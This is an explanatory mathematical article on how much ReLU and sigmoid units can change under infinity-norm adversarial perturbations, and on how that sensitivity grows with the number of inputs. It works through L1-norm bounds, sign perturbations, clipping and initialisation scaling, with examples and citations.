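# Sensitivity of ReLU and sigmoid units to infinity-norm perturbations, and its growth with the number of inputs

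## What does sensitivity to an infinity-norm perturbation mean?

The sensitivity of an artificial neuron measures how much its output can change when someone alters its inputs slightly. In the infinity-norm version, an attacker may change every input at once, but no single input by more than a small amount ε. The sensitivity is the largest change in output that the attacker can cause, divided by ε. The measure comes from research on adversarial attacks, in which small, deliberate changes to an image or a sound recording cause a machine-learning system to give a wrong answer.

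### Units and activation functions

An artificial neural network consists of many simple functions called units, or artificial neurons. A unit has one number, a weight, for each of its inputs, and one further number, the bias. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and then adds the bias. For inputs x = (x₁, …, xₙ), weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ) and bias b, the result is

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

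This number z is the pre-activation. The unit applies a fixed activation function to z to produce its output. In a network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without activation functions between them, the layers together would amount to a single weighted sum.

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, max(0, z), replaces a negative z with zero and leaves a positive z unchanged, so its slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope is largest at z = 0, where it is 1/4, and falls quickly on both sides, to below 0.007 at z = 5.

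Suppose a unit has weights (0.5, −1, 2) and bias −0.1, and receives the inputs (1, 0.5, 0.2). The weighted sum is 0.4 and the pre-activation is 0.3, so a ReLU unit outputs 0.3 and a sigmoid unit outputs about 0.57. If the bias were −1, the pre-activation would be −0.6, so the ReLU unit would output 0 and the sigmoid unit about 0.35.

Training sets the weights and biases, and an attacker who acts after training changes only the input x. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) assume that this attacker knows every weight and bias in the network. They consider this assumption conservative because an attacker without that access can often train a substitute network, attack it, and transfer the attack to the original.

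### Adversarial examples

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that causes a trained model to misclassify or misbehave. Usually the modification is also slight enough that a person would still give the input its original label. NIST traces the idea to work from 1988 and to demonstrations against linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found effective ways to construct such inputs for neural networks, and one of the groups, Szegedy and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples".

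Perturbations that change a network's classification can be very small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the class that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, assigned to a photograph by altering each input value by 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. Carlini and Wagner report a similar result with Inception v3, another image network, after altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

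Researchers have to measure a "slight" or "very small" change to an image before they can prove or test anything about it. An image is a list of numbers, one per pixel if it is grey, so the difference between an original and its altered copy is also a list of numbers. The measure must reduce that list to a single number that gives the size of the change.

### Three norms and a box

A norm does this. Suppose an attacker brightens the first of three pixels by 0.3, darkens the second by 0.4 and leaves the third alone. The change is the vector v = (0.3, −0.4, 0), and it has a different size under each of the three common norms:

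- The L1 norm adds the absolute values: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.5.
- The infinity norm is the largest absolute value: 0.4.

All three are p-norms, with the formula (|v₁|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the first two. As p grows, the largest |vᵢ| makes up a larger share of the sum, and as p approaches infinity the norm approaches that largest value, hence the name "infinity norm".

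Limiting the infinity norm of a change to ε means that each input's new value must lie between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. Carlini and Wagner describe ε as a maximum budget for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels the attacker alters. The allowed inputs fill a box of half-width ε centred on x. The box is a square with two inputs and a cube with three. With n inputs it has 2ⁿ corners, and at each corner every input has moved up or down by the full ε.

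An infinity-norm limit applies to each input separately, so an attacker can change all n inputs by the full ε at once. Under an L1 or L2 limit, a large change to one input reduces how much the others can change.

In practice, the box is sometimes restricted to valid inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, for example, an altered image with a pixel at 1.05 is not a valid image. Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019), in *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore count a point of the box as an ε-perturbation only if it is also a valid input, and they call it an ε-adversarial example if it changes the classifier's prediction. The construction also assumes inputs that can vary continuously, such as images and sound. Text is discrete, which NIST lists among the main difficulties in applying the idea to language.

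### Why the infinity norm?

Goodfellow and colleagues justify using the infinity norm by the limited precision of sensors. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. If every component of a change is smaller than the data's precision ε, a classifier should give both inputs the same label, provided the classes are well separated. The infinity norm is a natural way to express this condition because it is below ε exactly when every component of the change is smaller than ε in size.

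This is a good argument for tiny budgets, but not for the larger ones that experimenters often use. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25, about sixty times the smallest difference an 8-bit pixel can record. They justify this value differently, noting that each MNIST pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink" and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

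Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the infinity norm a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". Their reservation is that it takes no account of how many pixels change. A change of ε to the pixel in the top left corner has the same infinity norm as a change of ε across the whole picture, although to a human eye the second is plainly the larger. The L1 and L2 norms do tell the two apart, as the figures for an MNIST-sized image show:

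| Change to an image of 784 pixels | L1 norm | L2 norm | Infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at one pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 at every pixel | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Tanay and Griffin use the L2 norm instead, but they think the choice of norm matters little in practice, except that it determines the direction in which an attacker should move.

None of these norms matches how people perceive changes to an image. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports tests of how much an image must change before people notice. If people judged by the infinity norm, they would notice every kind of change at about the same infinity-norm value. But for one photograph of a cat, the median value at which people noticed was 35 for one box-shaped change and 12 for another covering a different number of pixels. The L1 and L2 norms and a count of altered pixels failed the same kind of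 test.

So the infinity norm is best taken as a convention with a sound basis at very small ε, rather than as a model of what people see. It still determines which combinations of changes count as equally large, and under it, changing more inputs by the same amount does not make a perturbation larger.

### The definition of sensitivity

The definition comes from de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, a technical report that compares ReLU and sigmoid units with a new, bell-shaped kind of unit. Let f be a function that turns n numbers into one, such as a single unit, and let B_ε(x) be the box of half-width ε around the input x. The sensitivity of f is

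s = sup over x of [ limsup as ε → 0 of ( sup over x′ in B_ε(x) of |f(x) − f(x′)| ) / ε ].

Here "sup" (supremum) means the largest value of a quantity, or the value it approaches if it never attains a largest one. "Limsup" is a form of limit that exists even if the ratio keeps fluctuating as ε shrinks. For ReLU and sigmoid units the ratio converges, so an ordinary limit would do.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a fixed input x and budget ε, we find the point x′ in the box around x where the output differs most from f(x), and divide that difference by ε. The local sensitivity at x is the value this ratio approaches as ε shrinks to zero. The outermost step takes the largest local sensitivity over all possible inputs. For a unit, the result is the unit sensitivity s.

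The function f(x) = x² shows why the two stages need separate names. If x changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most 2|x|ε + ε². Dividing by ε gives 2|x| + ε, which approaches 2|x| as ε approaches 0. The local sensitivity is therefore 0 at x = 0, 2 at x = 1 and 20 at x = 10. It has no upper bound over the real numbers, so s is infinite. If x is restricted to values between 0 and 1, s is 2.

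A ReLU unit whose pre-activation is below zero outputs 0 throughout any sufficiently small box around the input, so its local sensitivity there is zero, however large its unit sensitivity s is. Unit sensitivity describes the input where the unit is most sensitive, and since x ranges over every list of n real numbers, that input may not resemble anything in the data. De Alfaro gives s as the L1 norm of the weights for a ReLU unit and a quarter of that norm for a sigmoid unit.

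The definition doesn't use a derivative, so it applies even at the kink of the ReLU function, where no derivative exists. It doesn't use class labels either. De Alfaro calls the quantity "sensitivity to adversarial attacks", but it measures the change in a numerical output, which may or may not be enough to change a classification.

### Sensitivity as a Lipschitz constant

A function's Lipschitz constant is a limit on how steep the function can be. It is the smallest number L such that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The distance can be measured in any norm, and each norm gives its own constant. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke et al., 2025) defines the constant this way for every p-norm and singles out the infinity norm as especially relevant to images.

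The unit sensitivity s equals the unit's Lipschitz constant for the infinity norm, even though a Lipschitz constant compares points at any distance and s is defined using only vanishingly small boxes. One half of the equality, that s is at most the Lipschitz constant, follows directly from the definitions. If the output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs, then it changes by at most Lε within a box of half-width ε, so no local sensitivity can exceed L.

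For the other half, we can divide the straight line from an input x to a distant input y into very short steps. On each step the output changes by at most about s times the step's length, and the lengths add up to the distance from x to y, so the total change is at most s times that distance. *Infinitesimally Lipschitz functions on metric spaces* (Durand and Jaramillo, 2009) makes this argument rigorous in a much more general setting. Its "infinitesimal Lipschitz constant" at a point equals the local sensitivity when distance is measured in the infinity norm.

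The argument requires a short path between any two inputs that stays within the function's domain. Durand and Jaramillo give the example of a function defined only on a curve with a sharp cusp. Its infinitesimal constant is at most 1 everywhere, yet it has no finite Lipschitz constant, because points on opposite arms of the cusp are far closer to each other across the gap than along the curve. This problem can't arise for a unit that accepts every list of n numbers. It also can't arise if the inputs must be valid images with pixels between 0 and 1, since the straight line between two valid images contains only valid images.

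"Local" has another common meaning in the literature. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses "local Lipschitz constant" for the largest rate of change between any two points in a chosen region. That region may be large, whereas local sensitivity is defined at a single point.

The equality also means that a unit's output can never change by more than sε for any budget ε, even though the definition of s lets ε shrink to zero. For example, the output of a unit with s = 3 and a budget of 0.1 can change by at most 0.3. A unit can't always reach this bound. For a sigmoid unit with s = 20 and the same budget, the bound is 2, but the output can't change by that much because it always stays between 0 and 1.

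## How is the worst-case output change of a ReLU or sigmoid unit computed?

A unit's output depends on its inputs only through the pre-activation z. We therefore first calculate how far z can move when each input may change by up to ε, and then how far that can move the output.

### How far can the pre-activation move?

Suppose the attacker adds δᵢ to input i, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The pre-activation changes from w·x + b to w·(x + δ) + b, and the difference is

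w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ.

Neither x nor b appears in this sum, so the attacker can move z equally far from any starting input. The largest value the sum can take is

a = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the usual symbol for the L1 norm of the weights.

To prove this, we have to show that no allowed perturbation moves z by more than a, and that some allowed perturbation moves it by exactly a. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms, and no |δᵢ| exceeds ε, so

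|w·δ| ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |wₙ||δₙ| ≤ ε|w₁| + … + ε|wₙ| = a.

To raise z by a, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. Each product wᵢδᵢ then equals ε|wᵢ|, so no terms cancel. This is the sign perturbation, δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ), where sign(wᵢ) is +1, −1 or 0. Reversing it lowers z by a, and by scaling either version down, the attacker can move the pre-activation to any value from z − a to z + a.

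Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, proves the same two facts for a linear classifier. He derives the bound from Hölder's inequality, a theorem about sums of products, and then checks that the sign perturbation attains it. If no weight is zero, it is the only perturbation that does, because an input that moved by less than ε or in the wrong direction would contribute less than ε|wᵢ|. To construct it, the attacker needs to know only the signs of the weights.

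Two of the original texts have small misprints at this step. De Alfaro's explanation of the ReLU formula sets an input with a negative weight to −ε instead of xᵢ − ε. With ε = 0.1, this would turn an input of 1 into −0.1, a change eleven times the limit. The introduction to the same report has the correct expression. Goodfellow and colleagues give the best perturbation as sign(w), omitting the ε, although they include it in the change they calculate from it. Lecture notes from MIT give the full expression, ε·sign(wᵢ) for each input.

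The same number can also be computed from the ends of each input's range. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) explains that the weighted sum is largest when positive weights multiply the upper ends and negative weights multiply the lower ends. For a box of half-width ε around x, the weighted sum ranges over an interval centred on the original z with radius a.

This version extends easily to a whole layer of units. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compute the radius of every pre-activation at once by multiplying the matrix of absolute weights by the vector of input radii. They describe this procedure, interval bound propagation, as central to all recent state-of-the-art methods of certified training. These methods aim to train networks so that a verifier can prove that no perturbation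 within the budget changes the answer. The interval is exact for one unit, but it can be wider than the true range over several layers.

### Dual norms

The L1 norm appears here because the attacker's perturbation is limited in the infinity norm. For any norm, the dual norm of w is the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations δ with original norm at most 1. VinUniversity's *Dual norm* (2023), a page of an online linear algebra textbook, gives the L1 norm as the dual of the infinity norm and the L2 norm as its own dual. The dual of the L1 norm is the infinity norm.

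A different kind of limit therefore leads to a different strategy and a different largest change. For a unit with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5):

| Norm that limits the perturbation to ε | Best perturbation | Largest change in z |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm | Change every input by ε | 4ε |
| L2 norm | Change inputs in proportion to their weights | 2.35ε |
| L1 norm | Spend the whole ε on the input with the largest weight | 2ε |

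Dual norms also give the sensitivity of a whole unit. Jordan and Dimakis cite the rule that the Lipschitz constant of a smooth function with a single output is the largest dual norm of its gradient, and they extend it to functions with kinks. A unit's gradient is w multiplied by the slope of its activation function at z, so under an infinity-norm limit its dual norm is ‖w‖₁ multiplied by that slope. The largest slope is 1 for ReLU and 1/4 for the sigmoid, which gives the two formulas for s. The interval between z − a and z + a gives the same formulas, as well as the exact change for a budget that isn't vanishingly small.

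### ReLU units

The ReLU and sigmoid functions never decrease as z increases, so the highest output the attacker can cause is at z + a and the lowest is at z − a. The largest change is the difference between the original output and whichever of these two is further from it.

If z is positive, a ReLU unit is active and outputs z. Raising z by a then raises the output by a, while lowering z by a lowers the output by at most a, because the output cannot go below zero. The largest change is therefore exactly a = ε‖w‖₁ for every budget ε, and dividing by ε gives a local sensitivity of ‖w‖₁.

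If z is negative, the unit is inactive and its local sensitivity is 0. The output changes only if the attacker raises z past zero.

If z is exactly 0, the attacker can raise the output by a but can't lower it. Sensitivity is based on the largest change in either direction, so the local sensitivity is again ‖w‖₁.

| Pre-activation | Largest rise in output | Largest fall in output | Local sensitivity |
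|---|---|---|---|
| z > 0 | a | a or z, whichever is smaller | ‖w‖₁ |
| z = 0 | a | 0 | ‖w‖₁ |
| z < 0 | a − \|z\| if this is positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit sensitivity s is the largest value in the last column. If at least one weight is non-zero, some input makes z positive, so s = ‖w‖₁. If every weight is zero, the output never changes, so s = 0, which also equals ‖w‖₁.

Software that computes sensitivity from slopes can give the wrong answer at z = 0, where the ReLU has a kink. Jordan and Dimakis explain that any number from 0 to 1 is a valid generalized slope there, and that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses 0. A program that takes the local sensitivity from PyTorch's gradient at z = 0 would therefore report 0 instead of ‖w‖₁. Combining several ReLUs can produce a worse error. Jordan and Dimakis write f(x) = x as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has slope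 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at x = 0.

The upper bound on s also holds for a layer. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) uses the fact that ReLU never increases the difference between two pre-activations. A layer's output therefore changes by at most a norm of its weight matrix times the size of the perturbation. For the infinity norm and a layer with one unit, that matrix norm is ‖w‖₁.

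An inactive ReLU unit has a local sensitivity of 0, but a large enough perturbation can still activate it. When |z| is below a, the output can rise from 0 to up to a − |z|. For example, if ‖w‖₁ = 4 and z = −0.3, a perturbation budget of 0.05 gives a = 0.2, and the output stays at 0. A budget of 0.1 gives a = 0.4, and the output can rise to 0.1.

Researchers who verify networks call a ReLU "unstable" if its pre-activation can be either positive or negative, as Melis and colleagues explain. For a single unit, this means |z| < a, so an attacker can switch an active unit off or an inactive one on. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that the number of ReLUs a verifier could not prove stable rose with the infinity-norm budget in every network it compared. For units that read the input directly, this follows from the condition |z| < a, since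 a is proportional to ε.

### Sigmoid units

The sigmoid function σ has slope σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses this to prove that the slope never exceeds 1/4. The product is largest when σ(z) = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. This happens at z = 0, so the sigmoid is steepest there.

For a very small budget, the change in output is approximately the slope times the change in z. The largest change in z is ε‖w‖₁, so the local sensitivity is σ′(z)‖w‖₁. If at least one weight is non-zero, some input gives z = 0, and the unit sensitivity is

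s = ‖w‖₁/4.

The sigmoid is almost flat when z is far from zero, and a unit in this range is called saturated. At z = 6 its slope is about 0.0025, a hundredth of the slope at z = 0. A unit with ‖w‖₁ = 4 therefore has a local sensitivity of 1 at z = 0 but about 0.01 at z = 6. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) bounds the slope by e^(−|z|) for all z, so the slope falls exponentially as z moves away from zero.

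Saturation makes a sigmoid unit less sensitive to small changes in z, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers tune sigmoid networks to be mostly unsaturated because this makes them easier to train. A large enough perturbation can also move z out of the flat region, and then the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to how much the output changes.

The exact result for a finite budget comes from the shape of the slope curve. When z rises by a, the increase in output is the area under that curve between the old z and the new one. The curve is symmetric about zero and falls away on both sides, so an interval of length a covers the most area when zero is at its centre. The worst case is thus a move from −a/2 to a/2, or the reverse, and the change in output is

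σ(a/2) − σ(−a/2) = tanh(a/4),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

The same maximum arises in data compression. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and the sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability, so z corresponds to the log-odds here. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) proves that a shift of 2ε in the log-odds changes the probability by at most tanh(ε/2), where ε measures the mismatch between two slightly different versions of the probability, not an attacker's budget. Setting a = 2ε gives tanh(a/4).

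For positive a, the largest possible change, tanh(a/4), is less than 1 and less than the bound sε, which equals a/4. The bound is close to the largest change when a is small and far above it when a is large. For example, with s = 20 and a budget of 0.1, a is 8 and the bound is 2, but the largest possible change is tanh(2), or about 0.96.

The largest change also depends on where z starts:

| a | Bound sε = a/4 | Largest change over all z | Largest change from z = 0 | Largest change from z = 6 |
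|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.381 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.482 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.964 | 0.500 | 0.878 |

At z = 0 the sigmoid's output is 0.5, so it can change by at most 0.5, even though the slope is steepest there. At z = 6 the output is near 1, so it can fall by almost 1. With a = 8, the attacker can lower z from 6 to −2, which changes the output more than any perturbation from z = 0 could.

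For smaller a, saturation does limit the change in output. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* proves that when z changes by a, the gap between the output and 1 grows by a factor of at most e^a. At z = 6 the gap is about 0.0025, so with a = 2 it can't grow beyond about 0.018.

Logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes, consists of a single sigmoid unit. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the sign perturbation is exactly the most damaging one for this model. The sigmoid always increases with z, so the perturbation that moves z furthest in the harmful direction also does the most harm to the output, even though the function is curved.

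### A unit with four inputs

A unit with the same weights as before, (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), bias 0 and inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) has a pre-activation of 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The L1 norm of the weights is 4, so a budget of 0.1 gives a = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

To raise the output, the attacker adds 0.1 to the inputs with positive weights and subtracts 0.1 from the others, which gives (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and a pre-activation of 2.2 − 0.9 + 0.55 − 0.45 = 1.4. The opposite perturbation gives (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and a pre-activation of 0.6. Adding 0.1 to all four inputs would raise the pre-activation by only 0.1, because the positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

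A ReLU unit's output moves from 1 to either 1.4 or 0.6, a change of sε = 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. To reduce the output to 0, the attacker would need sε = 1, which requires a budget of ε = 0.25.

A sigmoid unit moves from 0.731 to 0.802 or 0.646. The fall of 0.085 is larger than the rise of 0.071 because the sigmoid gets steeper towards z = 0. The slope at z = 1 is about 0.197, so the local sensitivity is 0.79 and the first-order approximation predicts a change of 0.079 in both directions, between the two true values. The unit sensitivity is s = 1, so the change is at most 0.1. The attacker can't reach this bound from any z, because the largest possible change is tanh(0.1), which is slightly below 0.1.

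### Inputs that the data never reach

A ReLU unit reaches its unit sensitivity at any input where z ≥ 0, while a sigmoid unit reaches it only where z = 0. Real data may contain no such inputs.

Suppose the four-input unit has a bias of −8.5 and its inputs must lie between 0 and 1. Its pre-activation then ranges from −10 to −6, with the maximum at the input (1, 0, 1, 0). A ReLU unit with these weights and this bias outputs 0 for every valid input, although s = 4. A sigmoid unit has a local sensitivity of at most about 0.01 on valid inputs, although s = 1.

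The bias doesn't appear in either formula for s, but it helps determine which part of the activation function the inputs fall on. Two units with the same weights have the same s even if one is active on every image in a collection and the other on none. Measuring how sensitive a unit is in use requires calculating its local sensitivity at actual inputs, or its Lipschitz constant over a region that contains them, as Jordan and Dimakis do for whole networks. s is still an upper bound on both.

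### Clipping to valid inputs

The formulas for s also ignore the limits on valid inputs. Attacks on images usually clip each altered value to the valid range, from 0 to 1, as de Alfaro does in his experiments on MNIST.

When inputs are clipped to [0, 1], input i can rise by at most min(ε, 1 − xᵢ) and fall by at most min(ε, xᵢ). The attacker can still choose each input separately, so the best strategy is to apply the sign perturbation and then clip. The largest rise in z is the sum of wᵢ min(ε, 1 − xᵢ) over the positive weights plus the sum of |wᵢ| min(ε, xᵢ) over the negative weights.

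In the worked example every input is already at its maximum of 1, so the attacker can only lower inputs. Lowering the two with negative weights raises z by 0.1 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.15, and lowering the two with positive weights reduces z by 0.1 × (2 + 0.5) = 0.25.

| Output | Original | Range without clipping | Range with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.75 to 1.15 |
| Sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.646 to 0.802 | 0.679 to 0.760 |

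The possible rise and fall in z now add up to 0.4, the value of a. Their sum equals a whenever every input is 0 or 1 and ε is at most 1, because each input can then move in only one direction and contributes ε|wᵢ| to either the rise or the fall. If the inputs lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and ε is at most 0.5, each input can move by the full ε in at least one direction. The rise and fall then add up to at least a, so the larger of them is at least a/2, and clipping removes at most half of the largest change in z.

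However, clipping can remove all of the change in one direction. If every weight is positive and every input is 1, the attacker can't raise z at all. Clipping has no effect on the local sensitivity at an input whose values all lie strictly between 0 and 1, since a small enough box around it contains only valid inputs.

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) pushed the pixel values of CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, towards 0 and 1, and trained networks on attacked versions of the altered images. At a moderate setting, accuracy under attack was 79.7%, compared with 43.2% for the original photographs. They investigated whether clipping explained this difference, since it leaves less room for perturbations around values near 0 and 1. When they pushed every value all the way to 0 or 1, the volume of the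 allowed box shrank by a factor of about 2²⁹⁹⁰.

To test this explanation, Ding and colleagues let the attacks go outside the valid range, which makes the box the same size for every image. The differences in robustness did not disappear, so the lost volume probably did not cause them. The single-unit calculation helps explain why volume can be misleading. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each one divides the volume of the box by 2³⁰⁷². For a unit that takes those values as input, however, the largest change in the pre-activation falls by at most half.

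## How fast does the sensitivity grow with the number of inputs?

The L1 norm of n weights is n times their average absolute value. A ReLU unit therefore has

s = n × (average |w|),

and a sigmoid unit with the same weights has a quarter of that. If the average stayed the same as n increased, s would be proportional to n. Usually, though, units with more inputs have smaller weights, so the growth of s depends on how quickly the average weight falls.

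### Weights of a fixed average size

For n weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the sign perturbation changes the weighted sum by εmn, and conclude that the change "can grow linearly with n". De Alfaro omits "can" and describes the sensitivity of ReLU and sigmoid units as increasing linearly with input size. Both statements are correct if m stays fixed.

If a ReLU unit takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input and its weights average 0.05 in absolute value, it has s = 39.2. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs, so a unit with the same average weight has s ≈ 7,526. Changing every input by one 8-bit step, 1/255, could move the first unit's output by 0.15 and the second's by almost 30.

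However, the second unit would also respond very strongly to ordinary photographs. Suppose the weights are Gaussian with mean zero and the inputs have a mean square of 1. The size of the pre-activation is then typically √n times the standard deviation of the weights, or about 1.8 for the digit and 24 for the photograph. A sigmoid unit is saturated at z = 24. Designers avoid this by initializing units with many inputs to have smaller weights.

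### Weights at the scale of standard initialisation

Training starts from random weights, and someone has to choose their scale. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived a common choice for ReLU networks by following the variance of the pre-activations from layer to layer. If the weights have mean zero and the weights and inputs are all independent, the pre-activation of a unit with n inputs has variance

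Var(z) = n · Var(w) · E(x²),

where E(x²) is the mean square of an input. In a deep network, each input is the output of a ReLU unit in the previous layer. If that unit's pre-activation is symmetric about zero, the ReLU removes half of its mean square, so E(x²) is half the previous layer's variance. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by ½ · n · Var(w).

This factor compounds with each layer, so after 30 layers a factor of 1/2 shrinks the variance to less than a billionth of its original value, and a factor of 2 increases it more than a billionfold. Setting the factor to 1 gives Var(w) = 2/n. An older scheme used 1/n, which makes the factor 1/2. He et al. found that a 22-layer network could learn with either initialization, but a 30-layer network learned only with 2/n. The first layer needs only 1/n because its inputs haven't passed through a ReLU, but they use 2/n there too for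 simplicity.

A Gaussian weight with variance 2/n has an average absolute value of √(2/π) × √(2/n) = 2/√(πn). Multiplying by n gives the sensitivity of a newly initialised ReLU unit:

s ≈ 2√(n/π).

Quadrupling the number of inputs therefore doubles s. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) made this correction to the linear rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

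The square root arises because the terms of the weighted sum have mixed signs on ordinary inputs and largely cancel. With weights of fixed size, the sum grows only as √n, so making the weights proportional to 1/√n keeps it steady. The sign perturbation gives all n of its contributions the same sign, so they don't cancel. Each is proportional to 1/√n, and their total is therefore proportional to √n.

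Random units with the same number of inputs differ very little in sensitivity. The standard deviation of s is about 0.85 for any n, so almost every new unit with 784 inputs has s between 29 and 34.

The n in these formulas is the number of inputs to the unit, which may be far smaller than the number of values in the image. In a convolutional network, each first-layer unit takes input from only a small patch. One of the networks in He et al. uses patches of 7 × 7 pixels, which gives 147 inputs for a colour image and s ≈ 13.7. Enlarging the image adds more such units but does not make any of them more sensitive.

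### What the L2 norm implies

Weights with variance 2/n have an L2 norm close to √2 however many there are, yet their L1 norm grows. For any n weights, the two norms satisfy

‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √n ‖w‖₂.

The left-hand inequality holds because ‖w‖₁² is the sum of the squared weights plus products |wᵢ||wⱼ|, none of which is negative. The two sides are equal only if at most one weight is non-zero. The right-hand inequality holds because the average of the weights' absolute values is never more than their root mean square, and its two sides are equal only if all the weights have the same absolute value.

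The four weights used earlier, (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), have an L2 norm of about 2.35, so their L1 norm must lie between 2.35 and 4.69. It is 4, which is close to the upper limit. Gaussian weights also come close, with an L1 norm of about √(2/π), or 0.80, times the limit √n‖w‖₂. Their sensitivity therefore grows roughly as √n even when the L2 norm is fixed.

If only k weights are non-zero, the upper limit becomes √k‖w‖₂, because zeros add nothing to either norm. A unit with the same ten non-zero weights is equally sensitive whether it has 784 inputs or 150,528. More generally, a fixed upper bound on the L1 norm keeps s bounded, however many weights are non-zero. Such a bound requires the average absolute weight across all n inputs to shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

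| Weights | ReLU, n = 784 | ReLU, n = 150,528 | Sigmoid, n = 784 | Sigmoid, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average \|w\| = 0.05 | 39.2 | 7,526 | 9.8 | 1,882 |
| Gaussian, variance 2/n | 31.6 | 438 | 7.9 | 109 |
| Ten weights of ±0.5, the rest zero | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The first two rows are similar for MNIST because initialisation gives the 784 weights an average size of 0.04, close to 0.05. For the photograph the average is 0.003, so the linear rule overestimates the sensitivity of a newly initialised unit by a factor of 17.

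### What are the extra inputs?

Copying an input k times and dividing its weight among the copies leaves ‖w‖₁ unchanged, provided all the parts have the same sign. For example, if a unit has a weight of 0.6 on one pixel, replacing that pixel with four identical copies adds no information. A weight of 0.15 on each copy gives the same pre-activation as before, and the absolute weights still add up to 0.6. An attacker can now change four inputs instead of one, but each change has a quarter of the effect.

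If the signs differ, the sensitivity rises. Weights of 1.6 and −1 on two copies also add up to 0.6, so the unit responds to ordinary images exactly as before. But the two weights contribute 2.6 to the L1 norm, and an attacker can exploit this by moving the copies in opposite directions.

Random initialisation sets weights without regard to whether inputs are copies of one another. Replacing every MNIST pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels raises n from 784 to 3,136 and doubles the sensitivity of a newly initialised ReLU unit from 31.6 to 63.2. Dividing each original weight among its pixel's four copies would keep the sensitivity at 31.6.

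Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a related result for classifiers of any kind. They enlarge MNIST by turning each pixel into a b × b block of copies, and show that the limit on how robust any classifier can be stays the same if the perturbation budget is scaled to match. Their theorem uses the L2 norm, under which the enlarged version of a perturbation is b times as large, so the budget must be multiplied by b. Under the infinity norm, the budget needs no adjustment. However, the classifiers they trained in the ordinary way became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to the training process.

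How fast s grows depends on whether the inputs are independent. Suppose a weighted sum has n inputs, each with variance 1, and its output should also have variance 1. If the inputs are independent, the output variance is the sum of the squared weights, so the weights must have an L2 norm of 1. Equal weights of 1/√n then give s = √n. If the inputs are n copies of one variable, equal weights of 1/n keep the output variance at 1, and s = 1 for any n.

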